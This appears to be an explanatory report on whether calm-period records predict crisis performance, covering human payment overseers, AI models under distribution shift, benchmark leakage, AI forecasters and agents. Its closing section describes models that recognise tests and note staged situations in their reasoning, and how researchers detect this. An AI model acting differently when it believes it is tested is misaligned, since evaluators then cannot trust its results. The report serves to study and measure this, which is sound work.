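The overseer who does nothing has the better record unless more than about 2.4 per cent of payments are faulty. If faults rise above that level in a panic, the careful overseer has the better record. Even in calm times, the careful overseer is more useful if a missed fault does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a needless stop.

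The ministry should therefore score the share of faults caught separately from the share of good payments stopped. But faults are so rare that a routine record is weak evidence of how many an overseer would catch. An overseer who has reviewed 500 payments has seen about five faults. If they caught four, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true detection rate is 28 to 99 per cent.

### People miss what they rarely see

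An overseer's detection rate can also fall because faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner discovered this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled.

Many later experiments had similar results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. This matters because their real targets are very rare. In North America, for example, screening finds cancer in about three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

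The main cause is that people want more evidence before they report a target. They can still tell targets from harmless objects about as well as before. In an invented example, a screener at first misses 10 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of harmless bags. After weeks of harmless bags, the screener becomes more reluctant to raise the alarm. With the same ability to tell the bags apart, the screener might now miss 35 per cent of targets and raise false alarms on only 1.5 per cent of harmless bags. If 1 per cent of bags contain a target, overall accuracy has risen from 90 to 98 per cent, so a supervisor who looked only at accuracy would think the screener was improving.

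Quick feedback can make people more likely to miss rare targets. When nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find, people learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting road hazards in which people missed more hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback. In some tasks where people sorted objects into categories without feedback, they began to count more doubtful cases as targets when targets were rare.

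Some people are better than others at finding rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* shows that these differences are predictable, so selection can help. Improving detection by changing the task has proved harder. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only one increased detection. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

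### Hiding known cases among real ones

Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Many countries require it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take further training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

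The ministry could hide 50 faulty payments among the 10,000 real ones and block the faulty ones from going through. An overseer who caught 45 of the 50 would have a detection rate between about 78 and 97 per cent, a far more useful estimate than the routine record could provide. The ministry would also learn how well each overseer caught each kind of fault.

Test cases can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 per cent of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 test displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any extra false alarms. It made little difference whether the test displays came all at once or at random intervals.

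In the second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, and the researchers varied how many test displays contained each letter. Students' detection of a letter improved more when it appeared in more of the test displays. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because the test displays drew students' gaze towards objects that looked like the letter they had seen most often, without making them inspect more of the display. A further experiment suggested that detection improved because the test displays made the target seem more common, not because of the feedback.

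If all the hidden faults in the tests are duplicate payments, overseers may become excellent at spotting duplicates but no better at noticing that a failing bank has begun sending payments it can't cover. Their scores would rise, and the ministry might wrongly conclude that they were ready for a panic. The ministry could check for this by leaving a few kinds of fault out of the regular tests and later introducing each one without warning.

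The test cases must also look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some projected images contain visible flaws or show implausible situations. A screener who learns to recognise the flaws will get a good score without being better at finding bombs. Test cases are also not always the best way to catch more targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

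### Complacency about reliable systems

An overseer of an automated system has a further reason to stop checking it, because it is usually right. Researchers call it automation complacency when people check a system less often than they should and so miss its failures or respond too late. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems and occurred among experts as well as novices. In one experiment that varied reliability, people caught more failures when the system failed more often. But even with the least reliable system, they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand.

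So a system's good record can weaken the human check on it. An example with assumed numbers shows that this may do no harm in calm times.

| Per 10,000 payments | Older software, alert overseer | Better software, complacent overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in calm times | 100 | 1 |
| Share of faults the overseer catches | 90% | 50% |
| Faults missed in calm times | 10 | 0.5 |
| Faults in a panic | 500 | 500 |
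| Faults missed in a panic | 50 | 250 |

In calm times, the better software with the complacent overseer lets through one-twentieth as many faults as the other combination. In a panic that disrupts both programs equally, it lets through five times as many, at least until the overseer notices the change. The ministry would have had good reason to choose this combination based on its record.

The overseer will also be out of practice. Someone who reviews 200 payments a day would see two faults a day with the older software, but only one every 50 working days with the better software. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes the extreme case of systems that fail once in 10 million hours, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. These operators will probably never see a failure, so they can't stay practised at handling one.

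Reliability may not be the whole explanation. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, 16 volunteers supervised automation of varying reliability. The researchers expected their minds to wander more when it was more reliable, but found no such link. With so few people, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Understanding Is Key*, a field study of railway signallers, only partly reproduced the laboratory findings. Understanding of the automation, rather than its perceived reliability, best distinguished signallers who intervened often from those who seldom did. Those who understood it better were more content to leave it alone. That could be complacency or sound judgement about when the system needs watching. We could tell which only from how they performed when the automation failed.

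People who review the output of AI systems probably face the same problem. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* warns that doctors who rely on AI may lose skill and be unprepared when they have to take over, and that multitasking in an emergency makes this worse. The warning is based largely on experience with other kinds of automation, especially in aviation, so it doesn't show how many errors the ministry's own reviewers would miss. The ministry could measure that with hidden test cases. It would need to repeat the test after the AI system improved, because an overseer who was alert to the mistakes of an earlier version may trust the new one too much.

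### Drills and simulators

Test cases show whether an overseer notices a fault, but in a panic people must also decide what to do next, under pressure and with incomplete information. Airlines and nuclear plants use simulators for this, and hospitals run mock emergencies. The ministry could do the same with a simulated bank run.

The formula for calm records also applies to drills. A drill's predictive value is the correlation between skill in the drill and skill in the real emergency, multiplied by the square root of the drill's reliability. Suppose a short drill has a reliability of only 0.4 but measures a skill that correlates at 0.8 with crisis skill, while a long routine record has a reliability of 0.9 and measures a skill that correlates at 0.3. The drill is then the better predictor, at about 0.51 compared with 0.28.

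| Evidence used to pick the best of five candidates | Calculation | Expected crisis skill (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine record | 1.16 × 0.3 × √0.9 | 0.33 |
| Drill | 1.16 × 0.8 × √0.4 | 0.59 |

The drill is the better guide, although luck accounts for more than half of the variation in its scores. It would remain better unless its correlation with crisis skill fell below 0.45. Whether to trust the drill therefore depends mainly on that correlation, which is very hard to measure.

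To measure whether drills predict performance in emergencies, researchers need drill scores and real emergency results for the same people. Suppose an airline has simulator scores for 1,000 pilots, and ten of them later have a serious emergency. With only ten pairs of results, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant. The airline will also have retrained or removed the pilots who did worst in the simulator, which narrows the range of scores and makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Nuclear operators are even harder to study because serious accidents are so rare that there are almost no real results to compare. Medicine offers the best opportunity, since a hospital team may treat dozens of cardiac arrests a year. But emergencies that frequent are partly routine, and success in them may be a weaker predictor of how the team would handle something it had never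 seen.

The experiments on rare targets suggest that announced drills can mislead. People who know a drill is coming expect something to go wrong, just as people in the laboratory expect a target when half of the images contain one. An announced drill may therefore show how well they can respond once alert, but not whether they would notice the emergency in time. The ministry could start some drills without warning and record how long the overseers take to realise that anything is wrong. It could also have them settle a small share of payments by hand on days they can't predict, which would give them practice and show whether they could still do the job if the software stopped.

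## Whether an AI model's test scores carry over to changed data

Economists can't repeat last year's forecasts in a different economy, but researchers can test thousands of AI models both on data like those the models learned from and on data that have changed. They call such a change a distribution shift, meaning that the data a model is used on later differ from the data it was built and tested on. With 10,000 test items, luck moves an accuracy of 80 per cent by only about 0.4 points, so a model's scores on both tests are highly reliable. The correlation between the two scores is therefore close to the calm-crisis correlation, at least for that particular shift.

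### Accuracy on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, set the pattern for this kind of experiment.

1. They trained many models on the same data, varying the design, the settings, the length of training and the amount of data.
2. They scored each model on new items from the original source and on items from a changed source.
3. They plotted each model as a point, with one score on each axis.

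They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple older methods to modern neural networks. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line. The last column gives R², the square of the correlation.

| Original data | Changed data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | New photographs, collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| The same | Photographs from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
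| Photographs of 1,000 kinds of object | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |

The models still lost accuracy. The lines are straightest when both accuracies are converted to positions on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If Φ⁻¹ stands for that conversion, the pattern is

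**Φ⁻¹(accuracy on changed data) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on original data) + *b*.**

With *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0, models that scored 95, 90 and 80 per cent on the original data would score about 88, 82 and 72 per cent on the changed data. Every model becomes less accurate, but the ranking stays the same. This is a good argument for a finance ministry to choose the top-ranked model, provided it doesn't expect the same accuracy on the changed data.

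Miller and colleagues also offer a theory of why the line appears. In their simplified model, the items form two clouds, one for each correct answer. The shift moves the clouds closer together or spreads them out, which determines the slope of the line. It also pushes them in a random direction. When each item has thousands of features, that direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the directions the models use to separate the clouds, so the push barely changes how the models rank.

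The theory requires the direction to be independent of the models. The line can disappear if the direction is chosen by an opponent who knows the models, such as a fraudster who probes the ministry's payment software for weak points.

### Choosing from a shortlist

The R² figures may also overstate how useful the line is to a buyer, because Miller and colleagues included very bad models as well as very good ones. Suppose original scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the line has a slope of 1, and models typically lie 2 points off it. The correlation between original and new scores is then 10/√(10² + 2²), or 0.98. If a ministry is choosing from a shortlist of strong models whose original scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the correlation is 1/√(1² + 2²), or 0.45.

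*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 versions of one type of image model on eight changed datasets. The versions resembled candidates on a shortlist, because original accuracies within each of three size classes were close together, with an average range of 1.39 points. On the changed data, the average range was 3.80 points, and in one case the range was 11.85. The original ranking predicted the new ranking fairly well only for the mildest shift, and the accuracy gaps between versions widened as the researchers damaged the images more severely. All 3,000 versions took their settings from three parent networks, so they may differ less than models from competing companies would.

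Models trained differently can also follow different lines. When Miller and colleagues tested models on wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, models first trained on a large general collection of images followed one line (R² of 0.88), while models trained only on wildlife followed another much more loosely (R² of 0.54). A ministry that compares models across these groups could choose the wrong one even if the ranking within each group held perfectly on the new data.

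### Cues that reverse

A model's test scores may not carry over to changed data if the model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which learns to label any animal on grass a cow.

Suppose the ministry has three models that predict which banks are in trouble. In calm times, only troubled banks borrow heavily from the central bank, so heavy borrowing is an excellent warning sign. In a panic, the central bank lends freely, but only to banks it has found to be sound, so heavy borrowing becomes a sign of health. Treating heavy borrowing as a sign of trouble might then give the right answer for 95 per cent of banks in calm times but only 10 per cent in the panic, while a careful reading of the accounts is right for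 80 per cent in calm times and 75 per cent in the panic. The three models differ only in how often they rely on borrowing instead of the accounts.

| Share of banks judged by the cue | Accuracy in calm times | Accuracy in the panic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 75% |
| 40% | 86% | 49% |
| 80% | 92% | 23% |

Across these models, the correlation between test score and performance on the changed data is −1, so the ministry would do best to choose the model with the worst test score. As with the fund managers who shared an investment style, the ranking reverses because the models differ mainly in how much they rely on something that now leads to errors. If they differed mainly in how well they read accounts, the ranking would hold.

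Researchers have recreated this situation with handwritten digits, coloured so that colour usually goes with the right answer. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), algorithms did well where colour was a helpful cue and poorly where the link between colour and answer was reversed. When the training data included one set with the reversed link, the worst results were much closer to the typical ones. Training on data from even one past panic might therefore help, if the same cue reversed in that panic.

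Accuracy on familiar data can fail to predict accuracy on new data even when no cue reverses its meaning. Miller and colleagues reported one such failure in models that check tissue samples for breast cancer. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. The hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently.

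Part of that scatter may be luck, even though the test set is enormous. Many images come from the same slide and look alike, so they provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent images, just as twenty questions about one panic provide about as much as two independent questions. To test this idea, Miller and colleagues filled a test of ordinary photographs with altered copies of a few originals, and the scores on changed data became much more scattered.

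### Memorised mistakes

Training data often contain wrong labels. When models memorise them, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and on changed data can go from positive to negative, so that the models that score higher on the first tend to score lower on the second. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Accuracy on the wrong line* with coloured digits and with satellite images in which they had linked the region to the object shown. They trained more than 400 models for the satellite images.

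| Satellite images used in training | Correlation between original and changed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, fully memorised | Positive |
| Many wrong labels, fully memorised | Negative |
| Many wrong labels, not fully memorised | Positive but weaker |

A model can't derive a wrong label from the real features of an image, so it must use irrelevant details to reproduce that label. Suppose a model gets an item right by a margin of 2 points and gives ten irrelevant details a weight of 0.1 each. If the data shifts so that every detail moves 1 unit towards the wrong answer, the margin falls to 1 point and the answer stays right. A model that starts with the same margin but uses thirty such details, because it has memorised more wrong labels, loses 3 points and gets the item wrong.

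In simulations where some labels were wrong, larger training sets raised accuracy on the original data but lowered it on the changed data. This matters to the ministry because its records of which banks were "sound" will include supervisors' mistakes. The ministry could ask a supplier whether the model reproduces every label it was trained on, including the wrong ones.

Sanyal and colleagues also found that misleading cues without wrong labels did not reverse the correlation. But their changed data only weakened or removed the artificial link, so their finding doesn't rule out a reversal when a cue changes its meaning, as in the bank example.

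### What an average can hide

Data may change only in how common different groups are, and even this can change how models rank. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets, typically with 90 per cent of the items from a majority group and 10 per cent from a minority group. They then tested the models on an equal mix of the two.

| | Majority group | Minority group | Original mix (90:10) | New mix (50:50) |
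|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 87.0% | 75% |
| Model B | 96% | 40% | 90.4% | 68% |

When the data contained misleading cues, plotting models' accuracy on the majority against their accuracy on the minority produced a curve. Along part of it, models that were more accurate on the majority were consistently less accurate on the minority, like Model B. Along the rest, accuracy on both groups rose together. Liang and colleagues varied the cue's strength while keeping the amount of data fixed, and stronger cues bent the curve more. Without such cues, the results followed the usual line on the bell-curve scale.

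Liang and colleagues knew the groups in advance, whereas Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025) searched for unknown ones. Their program searches the changed data for a large set of items on which models that scored better on the original data do worse.

| Changed data | Models | Items | Largest set found with a correlation below −0.3 |
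|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 77% |
| Online comments, sorted into toxic and harmless | 710 | 52,823 | 47% |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 41% |
| Wildlife at a new camera | 2,980 | 6,122 | 25% |
| Sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 2,804 | 3,929 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all items but −0.60 over the 55,000 (77 per cent) that the program selected. Both figures can be correct because large gains on the other items can outweigh small losses on the selected ones. For example, if a better-scoring model does 2 points worse on the selected items and 20 points better on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by about 3 points.

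A search like this could find a pattern in pure noise, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the items using one set of models and measured the correlation on a different set. Randomly chosen items gave strong positive correlations, and the items that models most often got wrong gave correlations near zero, so the selected items weren't simply difficult. The selected items also followed a pattern, with models that improved overall doing worse on patients with certain conditions around the lungs and heart. But the program can find such a set only when the right answers are known. Researchers can therefore use it to explain a failure or to find a warning of one in old data, but not to identify the risky cases on the first day of a panic.

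The overall correlation is therefore reassuring only if the panic brings roughly the same mix of cases as the test, and it might instead bring mostly cases like the selected X-rays. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that popular tests produce a line because their changed data don't include shifts in harmful cues. If so, even many tests where the line held are weak evidence about what happens when such a cue reverses.

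A linear relationship between accuracy on original and changed data can even come from models that have stopped working. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) compared 4,615 model configurations on data such as census records, from which the models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Some models that received the records as numerical summaries from a language model gave everyone the same answer, which inflated the apparent correlation between the two accuracies. Suppose 50 working models average 80 per cent on the original data and 75 on the changed data, with a standard deviation of 2 points on each and no correlation. Adding 50 broken models that all score 60 and 55 per cent raises the correlation across the hundred to 0.98. The ministry should look at a plot of the scores as well as the correlation.

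### Testing how far a model depends on its sources

A model may rely on cues to where a record came from. If one hospital sends mostly severe cases, a model can learn to predict severe illness from that hospital's abbreviations. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, studied this with clinical notes and online posts. In the training data, positive cases were about four times as common in one source as in the other. The researchers reversed this ratio in the changed data. They scored each model on the group where it did worst.

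Original scores did not predict scores after the reversal. However, for each of the three main datasets, this comparison covered only five training runs of the same method, differing only in their random starting points. With five runs, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant, and near-identical runs are an extreme case of the shortlist problem. The study is therefore weak evidence that rankings of substantially different models fail under this kind of shift.

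In the paper's more useful result, Tan and colleagues changed the link between source and answer in small steps, and accuracy fell almost in a straight line (R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97). The ministry could resample old bank records in the same way, so that heavy borrowing is first a strong warning sign, then a weak one, then a sign of health, and measure how quickly each candidate model's accuracy falls. A model with a slightly lower test score might be the better choice for a panic if its accuracy falls much more slowly. This method only tests cues the ministry has thought of.

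### Estimating accuracy without answers

Once a panic begins, the ministry will have new data but won't know for weeks which predictions were right. Researchers have tried to estimate models' accuracy without knowing the outcomes, mostly from the models' confidence or from how often different models make the same prediction.

A common method uses a model's confidence in its predictions to estimate its accuracy on new data. If the model was right 90 per cent of the time on the original data, the method finds the confidence level that 90 per cent of those predictions exceeded. If only 76 per cent of predictions on the new data exceed that level, the method estimates that the model is right 76 per cent of the time on the new data.

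The agreement method uses a second pattern. When accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow the same one, and researchers can measure agreement without knowing the correct answers. Suppose, ignoring the bell-curve scale, that two pairs of models agreed on 95 and 85 per cent of the original items and agree on 85 and 70 per cent of the new ones. Each one-point drop in agreement on the original data then corresponds to a 1.5-point drop on the new data. On the same line, a model that scored 90 per cent on the original items should score about 77.5 per cent on the new ones.

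*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how well ten methods ranked models in the right order, using 29 changed datasets and 1,444 models. The table gives the rank correlations with the true order for a confidence method and the agreement method, and the number of the ten methods that exceeded 0.7.

| Changed data | Confidence | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially damaged photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
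| New photographs, collected like the originals | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Faces of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of one patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial damage, which earlier researchers had mostly used to test them, and worst where models relied on misleading cues. In the training photographs of faces, nearly all the blond people were women, so models were confident that blond men weren't blond. Liang and colleagues found that agreement between models overestimated accuracy when such cues misled them, because models that have learned the same cue make the same mistakes.

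For the X-rays, four of the ten methods had correlations between −0.75 and −0.86, so someone who used one of them to pick the best model would have tended to pick one of the worst. Each of the last two rows covers only 30 models, made from six basic kinds, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the pattern is a serious problem for the ministry, because the estimates are least reliable when a cue has reversed, which is when the ministry most needs to know whether its ranking still holds.

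The most accurate model may not be the best at recognising unfamiliar cases and passing them to a person. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined 56 models and found that, averaged over detection methods, the ability to recognise unfamiliar cases first rose and then fell as accuracy on the original data increased.

Checking a few cases by hand is more dependable. To compare two models, the ministry needs answers only for the cases on which they disagree, since on the rest both are right or both are wrong. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 200 new cases, and one model is right on 40 and the other on 20. The first model's accuracy across all 200 cases is then 10 percentage points higher, a lead of about 2.6 standard errors if the cases are independent. The ministry might be able to investigate 60 cases carefully within days, but banks in the same panic would amount to fewer than 60 independent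 cases.

### Fresh questions and leaked ones

Most of these experiments used image models, but an older result for language models is encouraging. Miller and colleagues describe how researchers wrote a new version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by closely following the original procedure. Models' scores on the two versions fell almost perfectly on a line when plotted against each other, so a model's score on the original closely predicted its score on the new version.

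Large language models are now trained on so much of the web that their training data may include published tests. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about images. Web-scale collections cover so many styles that they may include the ones a test treats as unfamiliar.

Leaked questions can reverse a ranking even if nothing else changes. If a model remembers the answers to a share *m* of the test and would get a share *p* of fresh questions right, then

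**public score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*.**

Suppose one model gets 70 per cent of fresh questions right and was trained on none of the test questions. Another gets 64 per cent of fresh questions right but has memorised 40 per cent of the test answers, so it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.64, or about 78 per cent, on the test. The second model leads by 8 points on the public test but trails by 6 on fresh questions. If both had memorised 40 per cent of the answers, the test would rank them correctly, but the gap would shrink from 6 points to 3.6 and chance could more easily hide it.

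The ministry can check for memorisation by writing its own questions, or by changing the names and amounts in public ones so that a remembered answer is wrong. It can then compare each model's scores on the public and new questions. A model that does much worse on the new questions than others with similar public scores has probably memorised part of the public test, though it may also depend on some cue that the rewriting removed. If every model has memorised about the same amount, none will stand out, and only the scores on the new questions will show how good they are.

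A model can't answer new questions from memory, but questions about ordinary quarters don't test how it would perform in a crisis. Some questions should therefore describe situations in which familiar warning signs have changed their meaning, such as a sound bank that borrows heavily from the central bank. The ministry should also keep the questions private, because a later version of the model may be trained on anything the ministry publishes.

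## What an AI agent's or AI forecaster's history is worth in new conditions

Even if the ministry keeps new questions about an old crisis private, the model may know how the crisis ended. A language model trained on text up to 2025 has learned a great deal about the panic of 2008. If the ministry gives it documents from the summer of 2008 and asks for a forecast of the autumn, it may recall the answer instead of working it out. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, explain that using only documents from before the event doesn't solve this, because the knowledge is already in the model. Telling the model to ignore later events has limited effect, and a model may recognise the episode even after researchers change the names.

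The safest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask it about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this. Epoch AI points out that no model can have learned the answers in training. Tests on questions whose answers are already known provide weaker evidence. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a number of papers that claim language models beat superforecasters relied on such tests.

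A model's clean record can therefore begin only after its training data end. The leading models of late 2026 are all newer than the crises of 2008 and 2020, so none has a clean record in either. An economist who published forecasts in 2008 has at least a short clean record from that crisis.

### Level with the superforecasters

AI forecasters caught up with the best human forecasters during 2026. In April, superforecasters still led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on ForecastBench's market questions, which come from prediction markets and similar platforms, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, Cassi AI's system had overtaken the superforecasters on these questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were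 statistically level with superforecasters overall. On questions that a program generates from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes the comparison. Its paper *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the contest compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score on different questions. The Institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes another objection, that with enough AI entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. This is the same coin-flipping problem, but it is less convincing now that several companies'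 systems have reached the mark.

Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time avoid the problem of the fixed human score. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten top AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score for each season, where zero would be a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

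| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was so small that luck could easily explain it. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so an ordinary bot is a much worse choice than that small lead suggests. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first place. De Neufville, who works with one of the AI companies, reports that count in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

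### No separate score for turbulent times

These standings combine questions from quiet and turbulent periods, so they don't show whether AI forecasters still match people when conditions change abruptly. Someone could test this by choosing a measure of turbulence in advance, such as swings in share prices, and comparing the gap in accuracy between bots and professionals in the most turbulent weeks with the gap in other weeks. The Metaculus contests would suit this test better than ForecastBench, because people and bots would have made their forecasts during the same weeks.

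Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, and that the next task is to learn how this success fades on other kinds. One of these is the conditional question, which asks what will happen if something else happens first. In a panic, many of the ministry's questions would be conditional, such as whether the run would stop if the government guaranteed all deposits. Conditional questions are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

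An AI forecaster's good record may also depend on the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question, so a forecaster can do well by staying close to it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters with enough settled questions had done worse than the price they were given. After a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once, none had done better, including the superforecasters. Copying a good price is sensible, but it gives the ministry nothing it couldn't get from the market for free. If the market misses the start of a panic, as the stock market did in February 2020, a forecaster that copies the price will miss it too. The ministry should score the forecasts where a candidate departed from the price.

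### Trading in rising and falling markets

Trading studies can compare performance in calm and crisis more directly, because researchers can sort past years by what the market did, but few have done so. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading by language models and found only four that reported separate results for at least two defined market periods. Of ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more.

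Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that a short test can be misleading. A trading system called FinMem had reportedly gained 62 per cent on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023, while the shares lost 20 per cent. When the researchers reran it with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, it gained 20 per cent with one and 5 per cent with the other.

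They then built a longer test, FINSABER, which covers 2004 to 2024. It picks stocks by fixed rules and includes companies that later left the stock exchange, so nobody can choose the winners with hindsight. The table compares FinMem and a similar system, FinAgent, with buying and holding the shares. The last two columns give the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, for years in which the US market rose or fell by at least 20 per cent.

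| | Yearly return, randomly chosen stocks | Yearly return, recent winners | Sharpe ratio, rising years | Sharpe ratio, falling years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 9.9% | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 14.0% | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | 3.6% | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the AI systems were too cautious when the market rose and took too much risk when it fell. For the ministry, it matters more that the three systems ranked in the same order in both kinds of year, so their results in rising years would have correctly predicted their order in falling ones. The order did change when the other strategies tested were included. Buying and holding beat everything else in rising years. In falling years it lost money, while a simple statistical method that extrapolates from past prices still had a positive Sharpe ratio.

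The results for falling markets are probably evidence about only one crisis, that of 2008, because the US market fell by just under 20 per cent in 2022. GPT-4o's training data covered the 2008 crisis, which should have helped it, so its poor results are more convincing than good ones would have been. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the systems of late 2026 could do much better.

### Good at watching, worse at building

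The ministry may also want AI agents to do work such as checking payments or repairing software. An agent's overall success rate is a poor guide to its performance if a crisis changes the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own coding agents, gives a clear example. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79 per cent of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25 per cent when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

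Suppose the ministry's agent has the same two success rates for monitoring payments and for writing new payment software. If nine-tenths of its jobs are monitoring, it succeeds 74 per cent of the time. In a panic, the ministry might need new software to route payments around failing banks. If writing software becomes nine-tenths of the agent's jobs, its success rate falls to 30 per cent, although it is as good at each kind of job as before. The ministry should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of job, and look first at the kinds that a panic would make more common.

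To choose between agents, the ministry needs to know whether one that beats its rivals at monitoring will also beat them at coding. OpenAI's figures show only that some jobs are harder than others for its agents. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) is more relevant. In 50 days of live trading, language models that did well in one market did not generally do well in another, and a high place in a general ranking of chatbots did not guarantee good trading. However, luck alone could scramble a ranking of traders over such a short period.

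People also choose which jobs to give an agent. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, but the company cautioned that its researchers may have changed which jobs they delegated. If staff hand over only the jobs they expect an agent to manage, its record will make it look more capable overall than it is, and an emergency may force them to hand over the other jobs too.

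### When a model recognises a test

Test results are less useful if the agent can tell a test from real use. Developers have reported signs of this in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The written reasoning of some models includes remarks that a situation looks staged. Researchers can count such remarks, but they will miss a model that recognises a test without writing so. Researchers can also check how often a model correctly separates tests from real conversations in a mixed set. The most direct method is to compare what the model does in two versions of the same scenario, one obviously artificial and one as realistic as possible.

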